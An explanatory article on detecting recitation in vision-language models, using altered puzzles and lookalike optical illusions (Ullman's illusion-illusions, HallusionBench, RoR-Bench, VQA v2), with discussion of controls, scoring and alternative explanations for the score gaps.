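# Altered visual puzzles as a test of whether vision-language models look at the image or recite a remembered answer

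## How a small change to a puzzle can expose a memorised answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When a VLM gets a famous puzzle right, it may have worked out the answer from the picture or reproduced it from its training data, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore change a small detail of the puzzle so that the published answer becomes wrong, then check whether the model still gives it. If it does, they call this recitation, meaning that the model has answered a remembered puzzle instead of the one shown. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Recitation over Reasoning*, which presents RoR-Bench, a set of familiar puzzles with one condition changed.

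### From image and question to answer

A VLM joins a visual encoder to a large language model, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain in *Chartographer* (2026). The encoder is a neural network that turns the picture into lists of numbers, typically one for each small patch of the image. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the patches and the question as one sequence and writes its answer a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it.

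This procedure does not guarantee that the picture affects the answer. The likely continuation depends on the patches, the wording of the question and what the language model learned in training. A model's prior is what it has learned to expect of a subject before it sees the image. When the prior strongly favours one answer, the patches may hardly change the outcome. Saying that a model "looks" at an image is shorthand for its answer depending on what the image contains.

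Famous puzzles produce strong priors because they reach the model through text as well as pictures. A web page about an optical illusion shows the figure next to an explanation, and many books and forum threads give the explanation without the figure. A model can therefore learn from text that two lines in an illusion are equally long without ever comparing them. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured this kind of memory in nine language models by giving each model the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly.

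### The paired test

In the river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage over a river in a boat that holds him and only one of them. Without him there, the wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings and requires him to bring the goat back once. In *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, Williams and Huckle (2024) gave the farmer a boat with three secure, separate compartments, so he can take everything across in a single crossing.

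They put this version to language models in April 2024 and printed six of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo loaded all three compartments and pointed out the difference from the traditional puzzle. Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the traditional seven-crossing solution. Claude 3 Opus had listed the three compartments among the facts, but then put the goat in one and left the other two empty. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave garbled versions of the traditional solution, and Llama's left the goat alone with the cabbage.

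Another of Williams and Huckle's questions gives clearer evidence of where such answers come from. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant then does better to switch. They removed the step in which the host opens a door, so he only offers a swap and switching gains nothing. All five models whose answers they printed recommended switching on the grounds that the host had opened a door, which does not happen in the altered question.

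The original item is the puzzle as published, and the altered item is the near copy with a different correct answer. Together they form a paired item. The default answer, here seven crossings, is right for the original item but wrong for the altered one. The test measures the gap, which is accuracy on original items minus accuracy on altered items, in percentage points.

Williams and Huckle asked only the altered questions, so their results can't show a gap between performance on the original and altered versions. *LLM+AL* (2025), a study of planning problems, reports results for both versions of one river-crossing puzzle. ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved the basic puzzle but failed a variant with a shorter solution, while o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, solved both. Williams and Huckle also kept a question only if at least one of their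 models failed it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) has a stricter rule, which requires puzzle writers to start again if large models do not fall for the altered puzzle. Sets built this way can establish that recitation happens, but their failure rates overstate how common it is.

The same test works with pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in different directions, which make one line look longer. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew the arrowheads on lines that really do differ in length and asked which was longer. The default answer, that the lines only seem to differ, is now visibly false. Ullman describes the altered river crossing as a verbal relative of these pictures.

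### An older version: VQA v2

Testing with paired images predates today's VLMs. Visual question answering (VQA) was already a standard task in the mid-2010s, but many questions in its main dataset could be answered correctly by guessing. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image was right 87% of the time, because the question writers could see the picture and tended to ask about things in it.

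*Yin and Yang* (2015) had dealt with this for clip-art scenes, which a person can rearrange until the answer to a question changes from yes to no. Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs in VQA v2. For each image and question, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) reproduces a typical pair, in which the same question about colour applies to two photographs of differently coloured fire hydrants. The best 2016 model in Goyal and colleagues' comparison, trained on the old data, fell from 60.4% on the old test images to 54.2% on the balanced ones. A model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%.

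VQA v2 mainly tests whether models rely on priors about types of question, rather than on memory of a particular puzzle. It also lacks examples where those priors are strongest. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, including one about the colour of a banana, because few photographs show a banana that is not yellow. Builders of later tests draw such exceptions or edit images to create them. In VLMBias, for example, models count the legs of a five-legged dog.

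### What changes, and what happens to the answer

A designer can alter the question, alter the image or remove the image, and each supports a different conclusion. If only the question changes, a model may succeed just by reading carefully, and it may fail because it misread the question. If only the image changes, as in VQA v2, the model can determine the right answer only from the image. If the image is removed, the remaining accuracy measures how well a model can answer from the text and its prior alone. In 2016, the question-only model scored 48.2%.

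The alteration's effect on the solution matters just as much. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, assembled 1,391 IQ-style picture puzzles, some of them adapted from public aptitude and civil-service tests. To keep models from recognising the adapted items, they modified shapes, counts, orientation or styling "while keeping the rule". A model can therefore still benefit from having memorised the method for solving an exam question, but not from having memorised the answer to that exact question. VRIQ guards only against exact recall, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues say they have reduced contamination from training data but not ruled it out. On the abstract puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9% at high reasoning effort in 2026, against 90.3% for people. VRIQ scores measure visual reasoning, but not whether a model detects that a familiar rule no longer applies.

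The three-compartment boat makes the old method itself useless. The design of Jiang and colleagues falls between the two. They redraw a published chart with new data and keep the question, so the method mostly stays the same but the old answer is usually wrong.

### The constant responder

A constant responder is an imaginary model that always gives the default answer and never looks at the image. Its scores are a reference point for interpreting those of real models. The table compares it with two other imaginary models on pairs where each question has two possible answers. The bias rate is the share of answers to altered items that match the default answer.

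| Imaginary model | Original items | Altered items | Average | Gap | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant responder | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points | 100% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Model that looks and never errs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0% |

A model that always gives the remembered answer does as well on the original puzzles as one that looks at the image, so a perfect score on them is not evidence of looking, however many items the test has. The average score across original and altered puzzles is little better as evidence, because a model that always gives the remembered answer and one that picks between the two answers by coin toss both get 50%. Goyal and colleagues used the same reasoning when they argued that a model without access to the image must get one of each pair wrong.

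A high score on the original puzzles can be a sign of memorisation. In the 2026 riddle study, the models that could complete more riddles from memory also solved more of the originals. For individual riddles, memorisation raised the odds of a right answer to the original by 43% and lowered the odds for the altered version by 24%. Familiar genres are also nearly exhausted as tests. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), whose models include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, all but three of 75 puzzles tagged as riddles were solved by at least one model.

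Real models fall somewhere between the rows of the table. Suppose a model recites on a share *r* of the items, and otherwise looks and succeeds with probability *s*. Its accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*)*s* on originals, where reciting helps, and (1 − *r*)*s* on altered items, where it does not. The gap is exactly *r*, but only if looking succeeds equally often on both kinds of item. If the success rate on altered items is a lower *s′*, the gap grows to *r* + (1 − *r*)(*s* − *s′*). With *r* = 20%, *s* = 90% and *s′* = 60%, the gap would be 44 points, 24 of them unrelated to recitation.

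### Other explanations of a gap

A model may also score lower on an altered puzzle because the change made it harder. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the question asks for the month of a line's peak. The original chart labels that month on the axis, but one altered chart does not, so the model has to infer it from the neighbouring labels. Of the models they show, only GPT-5.4 did so. Human scores can help check whether the altered version is harder. Fascendini and colleagues turned riddles into plain questions. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The nine models, all run without extended reasoning, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. People found the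 altered versions easier, so difficulty probably does not explain the models' drop. The study left out answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the human scores do not show that people are immune to reciting remembered answers.

Wrong answers also need to be sorted into repeats of the original answer and new errors. In tests published in May 2026, Jiang and colleagues examined how nine proprietary models did when the data changed in charts they had read correctly. On the hardest of the three chart collections, the models on average got 57.9% of the altered charts right, repeated the original answer on 9.4%, and gave a new wrong answer on 32.7%. Most of the errors were therefore not repeats, which the drop in accuracy alone would not have shown. Even a repeated answer can come from misreading the chart. Errors can't be sorted this way when a question has only two possible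 answers, because every error is then the original answer.

When an altered puzzle is worded ambiguously, a reasonable answer can be marked wrong. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution" because some of its altered classic puzzles had several plausible answers. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle but found that some riddles allowed another, so their main result uses more permissive scoring.

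A model may also detect the change but treat it as a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* describes a variant of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the breeding pair is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and computed the usual growth. Users do make typing errors, so correcting them is not always a fault. A designer can test whether this explains a wrong answer by stating in the prompt that the wording is correct.

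Poor perception is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out in visual tests. A model may process the image but fail to make out the altered detail, then fall back on the default answer, which looks just like recitation. There is independent evidence that perception limits models' performance. *CREATE* (2026) uses sets of pictures that point to a common word, such as a Danish flag, a French horn and a bear claw for "pastry". Models that could connect the words often could not identify them from the pictures. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had models describe a puzzle before solving it, and in 2026 about 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's descriptions contained a substantive mistake or omission. When its description was right, its answer was still wrong about 12% of the time, so better perception would not remove every error.

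A matched control helps distinguish recitation from a failure to see the difference. It keeps the property being asked about but removes the familiar pattern. For the altered Müller-Lyer figure, the control is the same two unequal lines without arrowheads. If a model cannot tell which bare line is longer, its failure on the full figure is not evidence of recitation. If it judges the bare lines correctly but calls them equal when the arrowheads are restored, it can evidently see a difference of that size, and recitation becomes the more likely explanation. However, the arrowheads may also make the lengths harder to judge by cluttering the ends of the lines.

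## Ullman's illusion-illusions: pictures that only resemble a famous illusion

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, ran this kind of paired test on ten famous illusions in December 2024. Psychologists usually study illusions because people's mistakes reveal how normal perception works. Ullman instead drew what he called illusion-illusions, pictures that look like famous illusions but in which everything is as it seems. *When Truth Doesn't Matter*, a blog post from a few days earlier (30 November 2024), reports that Alec Couros had asked ChatGPT to interpret a picture that only looked like a standard optical illusion.

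### The pictures and the questions

The ten originals cover length, size, brightness, colour and contour, and each has a lookalike. The duck-rabbit is a nineteenth-century drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, and its lookalike is an ordinary duck. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles seem unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. In the lookalike, one of the two central circles really is bigger. The grid illusion makes faint grey blobs appear where white lines cross, and Ullman's version has real grey blobs there.

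He also drew simple controls for every illusion except one, an elephant with an unclear number of legs. The controls test whether a model can answer the question at all. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, separate fragments give the impression of an undrawn triangle. The question is how many triangles the image contains, and the control shows one plain triangle.

Eight models received each picture with a short question, such as "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" This wording implies that one circle is bigger, which should make models less likely to wrongly call the circles in the lookalikes equal.

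### Scoring by resemblance to a person

Ullman scored each answer 1 if it matched a human-like response and 0 if it did not, because what counts as "right" is unclear for a real illusion. A model that reports no grey blobs in the grid is correct about the image but does not describe what people see. On an original, a model could score 1 by reporting the illusory impression or by pointing out the illusion. On lookalikes and controls, only an accurate answer about the image scored 1.

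As Ullman says, this is lenient. A model gets full marks on an original whether it is fooled as a person would be or repeats a textbook explanation, so only the lookalikes can separate the two. Ullman compared the results with four hypothetical patterns:

| Hypothetical model | Illusions | Lookalikes | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: responds as people do | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: treats anything resembling an illusion as one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
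| C: judges accurately and is never fooled | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: gives a fixed answer regardless of the picture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model C scores 0 on the illusions because it calls equal lines equal without mentioning an illusion. Model D's scores are averages over many items. On the Müller-Lyer pictures, a model that always answered "blue" would score 1 on all three versions, and one that always answered "red" would score 0.

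That example also shows a weakness in the design, because the line that is actually longer in the lookalike is the same one that the illusion makes look longer. A model that always answers "blue" therefore gives the same answer a person would on this figure, and only its results on other figures can reveal the problem. Reversing the inducers would solve this. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) and Watanabe's *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) both use reversed figures.

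### What the models answered

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the real illusions, but they also reported at least six out of ten lookalikes as illusions. The other five models (miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5) had more mixed results. They also got many of the controls wrong, so Ullman considered them closer to pattern D than to human-like perception.

Ullman then put the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro reported all or nearly all of the lookalikes as illusions, and their scores on the controls also fell sharply. This is weaker evidence of recitation than the result with the plain questions, because the added words are false for these pictures and a model may simply defer to the user's wording. The result does show that a few words of text could outweigh an obvious difference in the image.

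Even with the plain questions, all three leading models described some of the controls as illusions, including pictures accompanied by questions about whether horizontal lines were crooked or straight and which of two blocks was brighter. Their results therefore lie between pattern B and the results of a model that calls every picture an illusion, which would score 1 on the illusions and 0 on everything else. Ullman concluded that these controls had turned out to be illusion-illusions themselves, which is plausible because the questions alone may be enough to prompt that answer. For example, "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" strongly suggests the checker-shadow illusion, in which two squares of the same shade look different.

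However, a control that triggers the same error cannot show that the model can answer the question. In one task of *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a stricter rule, counting an answer about an illusion only if the model had correctly called the same two objects identical in an illusion-free picture. A large share of the models' answers failed that check. A similar rule would leave fewer than ten of Ullman's lookalikes usable for each leading model, but the remaining errors would be easier to interpret. The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2024. In October 2026, Watanabe still got illusion answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on the controls for five figures.

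### Do the answers come from memory?

Ullman argues that if a model reports an illusion where there is none, there is reason to doubt that it perceives real illusions as people do, even when it describes them as a person would. He thinks it more likely that the model has made "a lower-level perceptual match to nearby input in the training". His doubt is well founded, but a match to training examples is only one possible explanation for the errors.

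Another possible explanation is poor visual perception. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing the lengths of lines. This can't easily explain Ullman's Müller-Lyer result, because the lines in that lookalike have very different lengths, and it doesn't explain why models mention illusions when they get simple controls wrong. Language models also make a related error on riddles, which don't require vision. When Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from popular riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick anyway.

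In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) tested the memory explanation more carefully. They used 28 real illusions, 28 lookalikes and 56 controls without the inducers, and asked separately how each figure appears and how it actually is. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75.0% of the real illusions and Claude 3.5 for 60.7%, compared with 62.5% for people. On the lookalikes of the illusions each model had got right, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 3 of 21 and Claude 3.5 for none of 17. The models were nearly always right about the appearance and wrong about the reality, as if the textbook explanation still applied. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the researchers left out illusions on which a model had not given the textbook answers.

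The controls suggest different causes for the two models. Without the inducers, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly on 11 of the 21 pictures, so the familiar pattern accounts for much of its failure. Claude 3.5 did so on only 2 of 17, although it described the appearance correctly every time. It could apparently detect the difference but said it wasn't real, even with no famous figure in the picture. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest a general tendency to call things the same, or trouble with unusual abstract images. Their instructions may also have contributed, because asking about the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you" hints that the appearance is misleading.

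Models can also give human-like answers to an illusion they don't appear to know. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, never correctly named the Watanabe figure in 80 attempts. This is some evidence that they hadn't memorised an explanation of it. In 13 attempts, however, they took it for a different illusion, most often the Poggendorff, so its resemblance to a better-known figure may still have influenced them.

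Together, these results support a broader version of Ullman's explanation. The models may have learned that when a question asks someone to compare two simple shapes, the picture is usually an illusion and the shapes are usually equal. This prior could override what the picture shows even if the picture looks little like a famous illusion and the models have not retrieved a particular training image.

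### Ten pictures, drawn and scored by one person

Ten lookalikes are enough to show that the error exists, which was Ullman's stated aim, but too few to measure how common it is. If a model reports six of ten as illusions, a 95% confidence interval for its underlying error rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Even ten out of ten would be compatible with a rate as low as 72%. Calculating these intervals also assumes that the pictures are a random sample, but Ullman chose well-known illusions and decided how to alter each one.

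The lookalikes were drawn by hand, so the models tested could not have memorised those exact images. But Ullman published the pictures and the models' answers, so later systems may have trained on them.

Ullman also scored the open-ended answers by himself and recruited no human participants, assuming that people would get everything right. Shinozaki and colleagues criticised both choices and tested some of their own pictures on 52 people. The most common human answer was the intended one for every lookalike and control, which supports Ullman's assumption about pictures of this type but does not validate his own ten. Among the real illusions, however, only 28.9% of participants saw a difference in one drawing of the Ponzo illusion, which should make two equal lines look unequal, and the researchers dropped that illusion. Ullman concedes that people who know an illusion may glance at its lookalike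 and assume they know the answer, but he expects them to notice the difference on a closer look.

### HallusionBench: the same alteration used as a control

A year earlier, *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had included edited versions of famous illusions in a much broader test of VLMs. Of its 1,129 yes/no questions, 144 concern illusions, half about original images and half about edited ones. The correct answer is always what is physically true of the image, so a model that reports the illusory impression is wrong.

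Some of GPT-4V's answers in October 2023 tests closely resemble those Ullman later collected. When the researchers added real grey points to the grid illusion, GPT-4V denied that there were any, and named and explained the illusion. When they lengthened the top line of the Müller-Lyer figure, it called the lines equal and mentioned the arrowheads. Yet it made a similar mistake about two grey boxes in a picture the researchers had made themselves, for which it could not have remembered a published answer.

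Guan and colleagues also sorted errors by comparing the answers within each pair. If a model was right about the original and gave the same answer to the edited image, they attributed the error to its stored knowledge. Across the whole benchmark, they attributed about 22% of GPT-4V's failures to stored knowledge and 46% to misreading the image, with the rest mixed or uncertain. The 46% figure is hard to interpret because it includes any wrong answer about an original image, whatever the cause.

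The overall score for illusions does not show these distinctions. Ullman points out that a low score could come from failing on the real illusions or on the edited ones. On the Müller-Lyer pair, GPT-4V called the lines equal in both pictures and LLaVA-1.5 called the top line longer in both, so each got one answer right and one wrong. If they had answered every pair this way, both would have scored 50%, although GPT-4V would have been repeating the textbook explanation and LLaVA-1.5 giving the answer of someone fooled by the illusion.

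Guan and colleagues report a separate score for edited images, but it combines illusions with charts, maps and other material. By their automated scoring, GPT-4V got 37.7% on questions about these images, slightly below the 39.1% for random guessing.

*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a separate category of 19 edited illusions. On true-or-false questions, GPT-4o scored 76.5% on classic illusions and 50.0% on edited ones, while two human evaluators averaged 91.3% and 100%. GPT-4o's multiple-choice scores were much closer, at 72.1% and 66.7%. The multiple-choice questions also cover ordinary details of the image, which a model can get right even if it mistakes the picture for the famous illusion.

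## RoR-Bench: familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Models may also have memorised puzzles other than optical illusions. Yan and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Illinois built RoR-Bench from a wider range of brain teasers and children's puzzles. The April 2025 benchmark contains 215 pairs in Chinese, 158 with text only and 57 with an image. Most of the follow-up experiments used only the text pairs, so the researchers' explanation of recitation is based mainly on evidence from text.

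### Three rules for altering a puzzle

Seventeen native Chinese speakers collected simple puzzles from the Internet, mostly from blogs and children's puzzle sets. Leading models had to be able to solve the original puzzles. The annotators then altered each puzzle so that it needed a completely different solution, had only one reasonable answer and stayed as close as possible to the original wording. At least one of six moderators checked each pair.

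Changing only the numbers, such as using a speed of 60 km/h instead of 30, does not count as changing the solution, because models handle new numbers well. Replacing a black box with a transparent one does count, since anyone can then tell two objects in the box apart by looking. The rule against ambiguity excludes a puzzle about a running race in space where nobody can hear the starting gun, because a model might assume the race is inside a space station.

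One altered puzzle differs from its original by a single Chinese character. In the original, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts instead of sailing downstream, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and needs two hours to return. When Yan and colleagues tried the altered version in English, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still answered 12 hours.

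That answer is weaker evidence than it seems. English speakers told the researchers that neither "drifting" nor "floating" clearly means the engine is off, and o1 detected the change when the prompt used both words. A reader also reported, in a comment on the paper by Yan and colleagues, that o1 seemed to do better on a later run.

A puzzle about two cars gives a clearer result. The cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other and never meet. GPT-4.5 pointed out that "in opposite directions" could describe either case. Yan and colleagues then specified that the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west, but o1 still got it wrong.

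### When the old answer is still defensible

It is hard to make such a small change to a puzzle and leave only one reasonable answer. In one printed example, a police officer sees a thief 100 metres ahead and chases the thief at 5 m/s, while the thief runs at 3 m/s. The officer gains 2 metres every second and catches the thief after 50 seconds. The altered version adds that the thief has not noticed the officer, and the official answer becomes 20 seconds, which assumes the thief is standing still.

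The puzzle doesn't state that the thief isn't running. A thief who hasn't seen the police may still be running from the scene, and the Chinese text gives his running speed in the same words as the original. The English translation changes "runs" to "can run", which makes 20 seconds seem a more natural answer. A model that answers 50 seconds may be reciting, but it may also have read the puzzle carefully.

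Another example has a similar flaw. Four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river share a swimming ring that holds two, and they all have to cross within 17 minutes. In the original solution, someone keeps bringing the ring back, and the crossing takes exactly 17 minutes. In the altered version, the three fastest can swim without the ring, so the ring has to cross only once and everyone is over in 10 minutes. But the time limit is still 17 minutes, and the old solution still meets it.

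To see how often such problems affected the scores, Yan and colleagues checked o1's answers to 314 original and altered text puzzles and found 20 arguable cases. In 12, o1's answer partly reflected the change but relied on a different assumption. In seven, it gave a valid answer other than the expected one, and in one the automated judge was wrong. If all 20 were altered puzzles and o1 received credit for every one, its score on the altered puzzles would rise from about 30% to about 43%, still far below its 86% on the originals. The count of 20 may be too low, because the researchers who checked the answers also considered the thief puzzle unambiguous.

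### One word changed under the same picture

The image example that Yan and colleagues print shows a pattern of diamonds, each shaded from light to dark. The original question is whether the pattern as a whole appears to get darker from top to bottom. It does, even though the diamonds are identical. The explanation in the official answer is Mach bands, an effect in which the eye exaggerates the contrast where different shades meet.

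The altered question replaces "overall" with "each" and uses the same picture. The correct answer is now "no", because each diamond gets darker from bottom to top. A model that recognises the illusion can answer the original question from memory, but it has to check the shading inside a single diamond to answer the altered one.

Because only the question changes, a model could also fail by overlooking one word. It might also be unable to tell which way the shading runs. RoR-Bench consists only of pairs, with no matched control that shows one diamond by itself and asks the same question.

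In other image pairs, Yan and colleagues kept the question and changed the figure, as Guan and colleagues did when they lengthened a line in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The RoR-Bench paper includes no example of this type and gives one combined score for all the image pairs, so readers cannot tell whether models did worse when the question changed or when the figure changed.

### Scores on the image puzzles

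Yan and colleagues gave the image puzzles to 15 VLMs in early 2025, with five attempts at each item. Two models ran both with and without extended reasoning, giving 17 sets of scores. The mean gap was 35.2 points. The table shows eight of these sets. All are from models running without optional extended reasoning, except o1, which always reasons at length.

| Model (early 2025) | Original items | Altered items | Average | Gap |
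|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5-Preview | 91.2% | 17.9% | 55% | 73 points |
| o1 | 90.2% | 18.6% | 54% | 72 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 14.7% | 51% | 72 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 70.5% | 33.0% | 52% | 38 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2% | 38.2% | 51% | 25 points |
| Nova-Pro | 60.4% | 51.6% | 56% | 9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 33.7% | 46% | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.9% | 41.4% | 47% | 11 points |

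Most of the image puzzles have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of the altered ones right. GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o got fewer than one in five. With 57 items, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences among these three models could be due to chance. Guessing can't explain scores more than 30 points below 50%, so these models systematically preferred the default answer.

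Amazon's Nova-Pro has the smallest gap, 9 points, but this doesn't show that it used the images more carefully than the other models did. It scored close to 50% on both kinds of item, as a model that guessed would, and with so few items the gap could easily be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, also scored close to 50% on the originals.

The averages show this more clearly than the gaps. All 17 lie between 45% and 56%, roughly what any mixture of reciting and guessing would produce. If a model recites on a share *r* of the items and guesses between two answers on the rest, its average is 50% whatever the value of *r*, and its gap equals *r*. On this assumption, GPT-4.5 recited on about 73% of the items and Nova-Pro on about 9%. A model that regularly checked the relevant detail would have averaged well above 50%. The picture still mattered, since a model has to recognise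 the diamonds before it can recall what is known about them.

On the text puzzles, by contrast, models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered versions, with a correlation of about 0.72. For the image puzzles, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.8. General ability seems to have helped with both versions of the text puzzles. With the images, whatever raised a model's score on the originals lowered it on the altered items, as a stronger memory for famous pictures would.

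Models that seemed to guess did not choose at random each time. Random guessing on a question with two answers would be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. Nova-Pro was right at least once on only 57.9% of the altered items and GPT-4o on 19.3%, hardly more than their average scores, so they must have given much the same answers on every attempt.

A tendency to agree with the question could also produce such stable errors. The Mach-band question ends in "right?" and its default answer is yes, so a model that tends to agree would give the same answer as one that recites. Original puzzles whose default answer is no would distinguish the two explanations.

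### GPT-4o as the judge

GPT-4o marked the models' answers by comparing them with the official ones. This does not require looking at the picture, but GPT-4o was still prone to the error the benchmark tests for. Unless told not to question the official answer, it tended to dispute that answer instead of marking the model's.

Some official answers also contain more than a yes or no, such as "No, it is from bottom to top" for the altered Mach-band item. When Yan and colleagues tried this item in English, OpenAI's o3 answered no but gave an irrelevant reason about neighbouring diamonds, and they counted this as a failure. If the judge was equally strict, a model that guessed would score somewhat below 50%.

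The researchers therefore also tested seven models on image items with answers verifiable without a judge. GPT-4o scored 94.4% on the originals and 20.4% on the altered items, so its large gap does not depend on the judge. Some other scores changed considerably, such as SenseChat-Vision's on the originals, which rose from 56.8% to 76.3%. All the percentages correspond to a subset of 54 items, nearly the whole image half, so most of the change must have come from the scoring method or the new runs, not the choice of items. The seven models' averages were also slightly higher, between 53% and 61%, so some models may have detected the relevant detail a little more often than chance.

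Yan and colleagues call the puzzles elementary-school level but report no scores for people. Their altered puzzles are often simpler than the originals, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But people also miss small changes in brain teasers, and without human scores it is unclear how much worse the models did than an inattentive reader.

### Naming the effect

GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o did much better than the other models on the original images and much worse on the altered ones. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that these three were far more likely to identify where a picture came from, for example by naming Mach bands or the checker-shadow illusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did not name the effect. The researchers conclude that recalling relevant knowledge before answering helps with standard cases but can be harmful, because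 it may lead a model to miss a changed detail.

This is plausible, and it fits the errors on Ullman's lookalikes. However, the researchers don't report how often each model named an effect, and the models differ in many other ways. Recognising a famous picture may also lead a model both to name the effect and to give the remembered answer, without the first causing the second. Instructing the same model to name the effect in some runs and avoid naming it in others could settle whether naming causes the error.

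The Claude models did not name the effect, but they were still inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only a third of the altered images right and had one of the lowest averages. It recited less than GPT-4o but was no better at finding the answer in the picture.

### Do models treat the change as a typing error?

Yan and colleagues tested whether models mistake the changed condition for a typing error by putting a "Forced Correct" prompt before each puzzle. The prompt states that the problem is guaranteed to be correct and tells the model to follow the problem's literal meaning.

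On the text puzzles, this prompt reduced the average gap between the plain originals and the altered versions only from 52.0 to 46.9 points. It should have removed most of the gap if typing errors were the whole explanation. The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 rose from 29.9% to 41.0% on the altered puzzles, while DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, rose from 22.7% to 26.3%.

However, the prompt lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original text puzzles from 81.9% to 44.4%, because the model began to read them too strictly. When asked whether a betting game with coins was "fair", it declined to answer on the grounds that the term was undefined.

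On the images, the average score on altered items rose from 33.0% to 36.7%. GPT-4.5 accounted for much of this, rising from 17.9% to 40.7%, although it also lost 14 points on the originals. GPT-4o gained 12 points on the altered items and o1 gained 5. All three still scored below 50%.

Nova-Pro changed in the opposite direction, rising to 70.2% on the originals and falling to 36.1% on the altered items. The instruction was meant to prevent recitation, but it widened the model's gap from 9 to 34 points. This may be because a model takes the assurance that the problem is correct to cover the statement in the question, which might make it more likely to agree when asked whether the diamonds get darker, "right?" If so, the prompt is a poor test of the typing-error explanation for questions phrased this way.

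Even on the text puzzles, the small improvement does not fully rule out deliberate correction, because a model can ignore the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 often did so, acknowledging in its written reasoning what the wording suggested and then treating the puzzle as the usual one anyway. According to Yan and colleagues, models that reason at length did this more often, while the others usually answered without noticing the change. Extended reasoning therefore made some models more likely to notice the change, but not much more accurate.

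### Worked examples, impossible puzzles and an irrelevant poem

The remaining experiments used only the text half. People read more carefully when they know a trick is coming, so Yan and colleagues tried to warn the models in a similar way. Before each puzzle, they showed nine leading models five other altered puzzles with their solutions, which raised the average score by 10.3 points. A single example raised it by 3.8 points.

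The researchers also showed models the original puzzle and its solution just before the altered version, so that they could compare the two. This raised scores by 5.2 points, or by 12.5 when combined with the "Forced Correct" prompt. The best result was o1's 49.4%, still 37 points below its score on the originals. Seeing the original may help a model notice the difference, but it also provides a solution to copy. On an English version of the swimming-ring puzzle, o1 saw the original first, and its answer still had someone carry the ring back.

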